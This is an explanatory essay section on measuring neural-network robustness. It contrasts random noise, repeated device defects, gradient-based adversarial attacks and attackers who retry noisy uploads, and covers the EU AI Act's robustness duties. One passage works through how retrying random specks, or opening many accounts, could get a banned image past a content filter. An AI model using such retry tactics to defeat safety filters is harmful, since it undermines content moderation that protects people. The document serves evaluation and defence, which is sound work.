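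When noise is independent from one reading to the next, a system can also reduce errors by taking several readings and using the majority. Suppose a network misreads a particular road sign in 5% of noisy photographs, and a car photographs the sign three times. At least two of the three readings will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time.

### Noise that repeats

Taking more photographs doesn't help when the lens is scratched, because the same defect appears in all three. If 5% of cameras have a scratch that makes the network misread the sign, the majority of three readings is still wrong in 5% of cars. The error under noise is 5% in both cases.

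The difference is easier to see in a grid with a row for each image and a column for each camera, where a mark means that the network misclassifies that image with that camera. The error under noise is the share of cells with a mark. The tolerance-level error counts the images whose rows have too many marks. For a lasting defect, we need the share of marked cells in each column, e(c), which is the share of images that the network misclassifies with camera c. The average of e(c) over all cameras is again the error under noise, but the share of cameras for which e(c) exceeds an acceptable limit is more useful.

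As with the hospital scanners, a low average can hide a few devices that fail far more often than the rest. To find them, a tester must draw one distortion, keep it fixed for the whole test set, and then repeat the test with other distortions. The strength of the conclusion depends on how many cameras are tested. If 59 randomly chosen cameras all stay within the error limit, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of cameras exceed it.

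### A duty to each individual

A health service planning its budget can reasonably count mistakes over all its patients, but a doctor treating one patient can't offset that patient's high risk against someone else's low risk.

Suppose noisy scans lead to ten wrong diagnoses per thousand patients on average. Each patient might run a 1% risk, or 20 patients might run a 50% risk and the others none. The tolerance-level error at ρ = 5% is 0% in the first case and 2% in the second. It suits a duty to individuals better than the average error does, because Robey and colleagues define it one input at a time, so good results for some patients can't make up for bad results for others. Its main weakness is that it treats a patient with a 6% risk the same as one who is always misdiagnosed. Also reporting the average risk among patients above the 5% limit would show how severe their risks are.

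A hospital can also check each scan as it arrives, before anyone knows the correct diagnosis, by adding noise to copies of the scan and counting how often the network's answer changes. Webb and colleagues proposed this single-input measure. If the answer changes on 8 of 100 noisy copies, a doctor should look at the scan. The check can't catch a mistake that stays the same under noise.

### Attackers who can compute perturbations

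Adversarial risk is the measure that fits an attacker who can follow the network's gradient. Error under noise gives almost no information about the error such an attacker can cause, as the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights showed.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise anyone testing a defence to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except secrets that are easy to replace, such as random numbers generated anew for each input. Cryptographers follow the same rule, because a design seldom stays secret for long.

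The attacker's capabilities are harder to specify. Most research assumes the attacker can only make a small change to an image they did not choose. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make an unnoticeable change, and found no compelling example. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers won't mind, and someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

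They also tested a leading MNIST defence that withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Their attack left each digit alone and changed the background without limit. People could still read the digits, but the defence failed on every image. Low adversarial risk within a small perturbation set therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who can make changes outside that set. High adversarial risk is more informative. Carlini and colleagues accept that the usual size limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

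A worst-case score is still an average over images, as Wang et al. and Gilmer et al. point out. If 74% of images withstand every attack, an attacker who can choose from ten random images has a 95% chance of getting at least one vulnerable image.

Such an attacker may be able to submit ordinary, unaltered images until the network gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. This takes about 14 tries on average against Wang and colleagues' ordinary network and about 8 against their PGD-trained one. Adversarial training can make attacks that alter the image harder, but here it also raised the clean error, which made the test set attack easier.

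### Attackers who can only retry

Now take somebody who wants to get a banned image past a social network's filter. This attacker knows nothing about the filter, but can add random specks to the image and upload it again whenever the filter blocks it. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

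1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success per try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries | 1,000,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A filter that fails on one noisy draw in 10,000 has a very low error under noise, but an attacker could still beat it in an afternoon by using a script to try noisy draws until one gets through.

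The p in the formula is the failure probability of one image, while the error under noise is an average over images. Suppose the average is 1%. If noise always causes an error on 1% of images and never on the rest, an attacker with one particular image has a 1% chance of success however many times they try. If noise causes an error on every image 1% of the time, 500 tries succeed with probability 99.3%. These are the lowest and highest chances possible for 500 tries at that average, because each increase in p adds less to the attacker's chance than the one before. Network B in the medical example, which failed on 5% of noisy draws of every scan, would give a wrong answer on 90% of scans within 45 tries, while Network A could never fail on more than 20% of scans.

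Real networks lie between these extremes. Robey and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an 8.7% error under noise, but about 21% of its images were outside the 1% tolerance. An attacker with 500 tries would almost certainly succeed on all of them, so retrying would raise the attacker's success rate from 8.7% to at least a fifth of images.

The tolerance-level error is therefore a better measure than the SRR for this attacker, with the tolerance set to match the number of tries. To keep the chance of success below a small number s after k tries, an image's failure probability must be at most about s/k. For a 1% chance after 10,000 tries, that is one in a million. Confirming this by plain sampling would take about three million draws per image without a failure, so the rare-failure methods are well suited to this case.

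Some random changes cause an error in far fewer tries than pixel noise does. Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST defence by drawing a random line across each digit, and needed a median of six tries to find an error. If every image were equally vulnerable, each line would have an 11–13% chance of causing an error. The defence had been trained against small pixel changes, which did little to protect it against lines.

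Limiting the number of tries can protect a weak classifier. A website might ban people the first time they upload a forbidden image, as Gilmer and colleagues suggest. With a limit of ten tries per account, an attacker with a one in 10,000 chance per try succeeds only 0.1% of the time. But if the attacker can open 1,000 accounts, they get 10,000 tries, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 63%.

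Randomness inside a defence creates the same problem, even when the attacker submits the same image every time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They tested it on randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they ran the underlying network on 100,000 noisy copies and grouped the answers into votes. With new noise for every vote, the share of images that survived repeated submission kept falling, even when each vote used 100 copies. When they reused the same noise, resubmitting an image never changed the answer.

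Reusing noise gives the same average accuracy on a single try, but it concentrates the failures on certain images. This hurts the owner of a scratched camera, though it helps a defender facing a persistent attacker. Reusing noise may also help an attacker who can compute perturbations. DiffPure, one of the defences in the study, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when alternating between two patterns. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal rather than the randomness, although using a completely fixed pattern still lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 21 points.

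The same arithmetic applies to language models, which may answer billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability pᵢ that test request i produces a harmful answer. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which becomes the retry formula when the probabilities are equal. They found that a few requests often account for most of the risk, so they forecast it by extrapolating from the ten highest probabilities instead of the average. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

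### The dispute over residual risk

Researchers who favour probabilistic measures point out that no safety-critical technology is free of risk. Wang and colleagues argue that a self-driving car must cope with imperfect sensors, but that it is usually neither feasible nor necessary to rule out every harmful disturbance. *PRoA* (2022), which gives statistical guarantees for a network's failure rate, cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety in standards, for the principle that some risk remains after every safety measure. The paper compares this remaining risk to the occasional lost message that a communication system tolerates.

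Robey and colleagues argue that in control theory and operations research, a few rare events often account for most of the performance lost by designing for the worst case. They suspect the same is true of neural networks, because adversarial examples seem to occupy very small regions of the input space. Adversarial training gives those regions as much weight as all the others, and may lose clean accuracy by overcompensating for them.

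Engineers sometimes make this choice explicitly. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a safety argument for an AI-based track detector. The detector's developers assessed how likely an attack with adversarial examples was, then set out to argue that adversarial robustness was not relevant to the detector's use. They still required robustness under the operating conditions in its specification. The method requires a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application to approve the reasoning.

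Random testing can miss rare failures that an attack might find quickly. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion draws. If even a strong attack finds nothing, that is good evidence that no unforeseen accident within the perturbation set will cause a failure either, so attacks are useful in safety testing even when nobody is likely to attack the system. However, they give this assurance only when they fail, and they usually succeed on some images when used against image classifiers. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but not whether it is common or extremely rare under random draws.

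A second security argument is that any noticeable error under noise means the network is insecure. Under Ford and colleagues' distance formula, if a network has a 1% error rate under moderate noise, a tiny change to a clean input is enough to cause a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues cite an artificial high-dimensional dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the network's test error was below one in 100 million. This suggests that engineers could not realistically reduce the risk enough to stop a capable attacker.

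Wang and colleagues don't dispute this, and describe the SRR as a complement to adversarial risk, not a replacement. The real disagreement is over how likely an attack is and how much accuracy it is worth giving up to resist one. We can put numbers on this with two of their CIFAR-10 networks. Suppose a share π of inputs comes from attackers and the rest have only random noise. The noise-trained network has an error of 7.6% under noise and 99.8% under attack, compared with 11.9% and 59.9% for the PGD-trained network. Their overall errors are equal when

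7.6(1 − π) + 99.8π = 11.9(1 − π) + 59.9π

which gives π = 9.7%. The PGD-trained network is the better choice only if attackers supply about one input in ten or more. If a mistake caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an accidental one, the threshold drops to about 1%. A stronger attack than the one Wang and colleagues used would raise both thresholds.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for a network trained with adversarial logit pairing. This network beats an undefended one only if attackers with the assumed abilities are present at least 7.1% of the time. That may be realistic for a spam filter, but it is hard to imagine for road signs. They also point out that self-driving cars must cope with missing and fallen stop signs anyway, so it isn't obvious that a car should read ordinary signs less accurately in return for resisting changes nobody can see.

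Most of the team expected a classifier with errors in a larger part of the input space to be easier to attack, but Goodfellow replied that the volume of errors usually doesn't matter, because a one-step gradient attack can reliably find errors in a region with no volume. Volume does matter when an attacker retries at random, since success then depends on how much of the space contains errors. An attacker who can compute perturbations depends instead on how easy the errors are to find.

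### Accidents and attacks in European law

The EU's AI Act also treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* text requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and mentions adversarial examples. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists the two paragraphs as separate duties.

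Measures based on random noise fit paragraph 4, and adversarial risk fits paragraph 5, though imperfectly. An attacker who retries random changes seems to belong under paragraph 5, although each try is no different from accidental corruption. A company that reported only its average error under noise would miss this threat. Paragraph 4 also suggests achieving robustness through redundancy, such as backup systems. This works well against independent noise, but a backup camera with the same defect as the main one adds little.

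Neither paragraph names a metric or sets an acceptable error rate. Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the rules on robustness insufficiently specified, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) also identifies shortcomings in them. The Act does define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. For accidents, this is close to an SRR whose loss function reflects the severity of each mistake.

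The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The regulation gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason.

### Settings, measures and blind spots

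| Setting | Measure | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the same source as the test data | Natural risk | Later changes in the inputs |
| Independent sensor or transmission noise | SRR; error under noise if all mistakes cost the same | Inputs with a much higher risk than average |
| Noise that repeats on the same device | Share of devices whose error exceeds a limit | Defects absent from the tested devices |
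| Duty to each individual | Tolerance-level error | How far individual risks exceed the limit |
| Attacker who can compute perturbations | Adversarial risk, bounded by attacks and verifiers | Changes outside the perturbation set |
| Attacker who retries random changes | Tolerance-level error, with ρ set by the number of tries | More tries, or cleverer changes, than expected |
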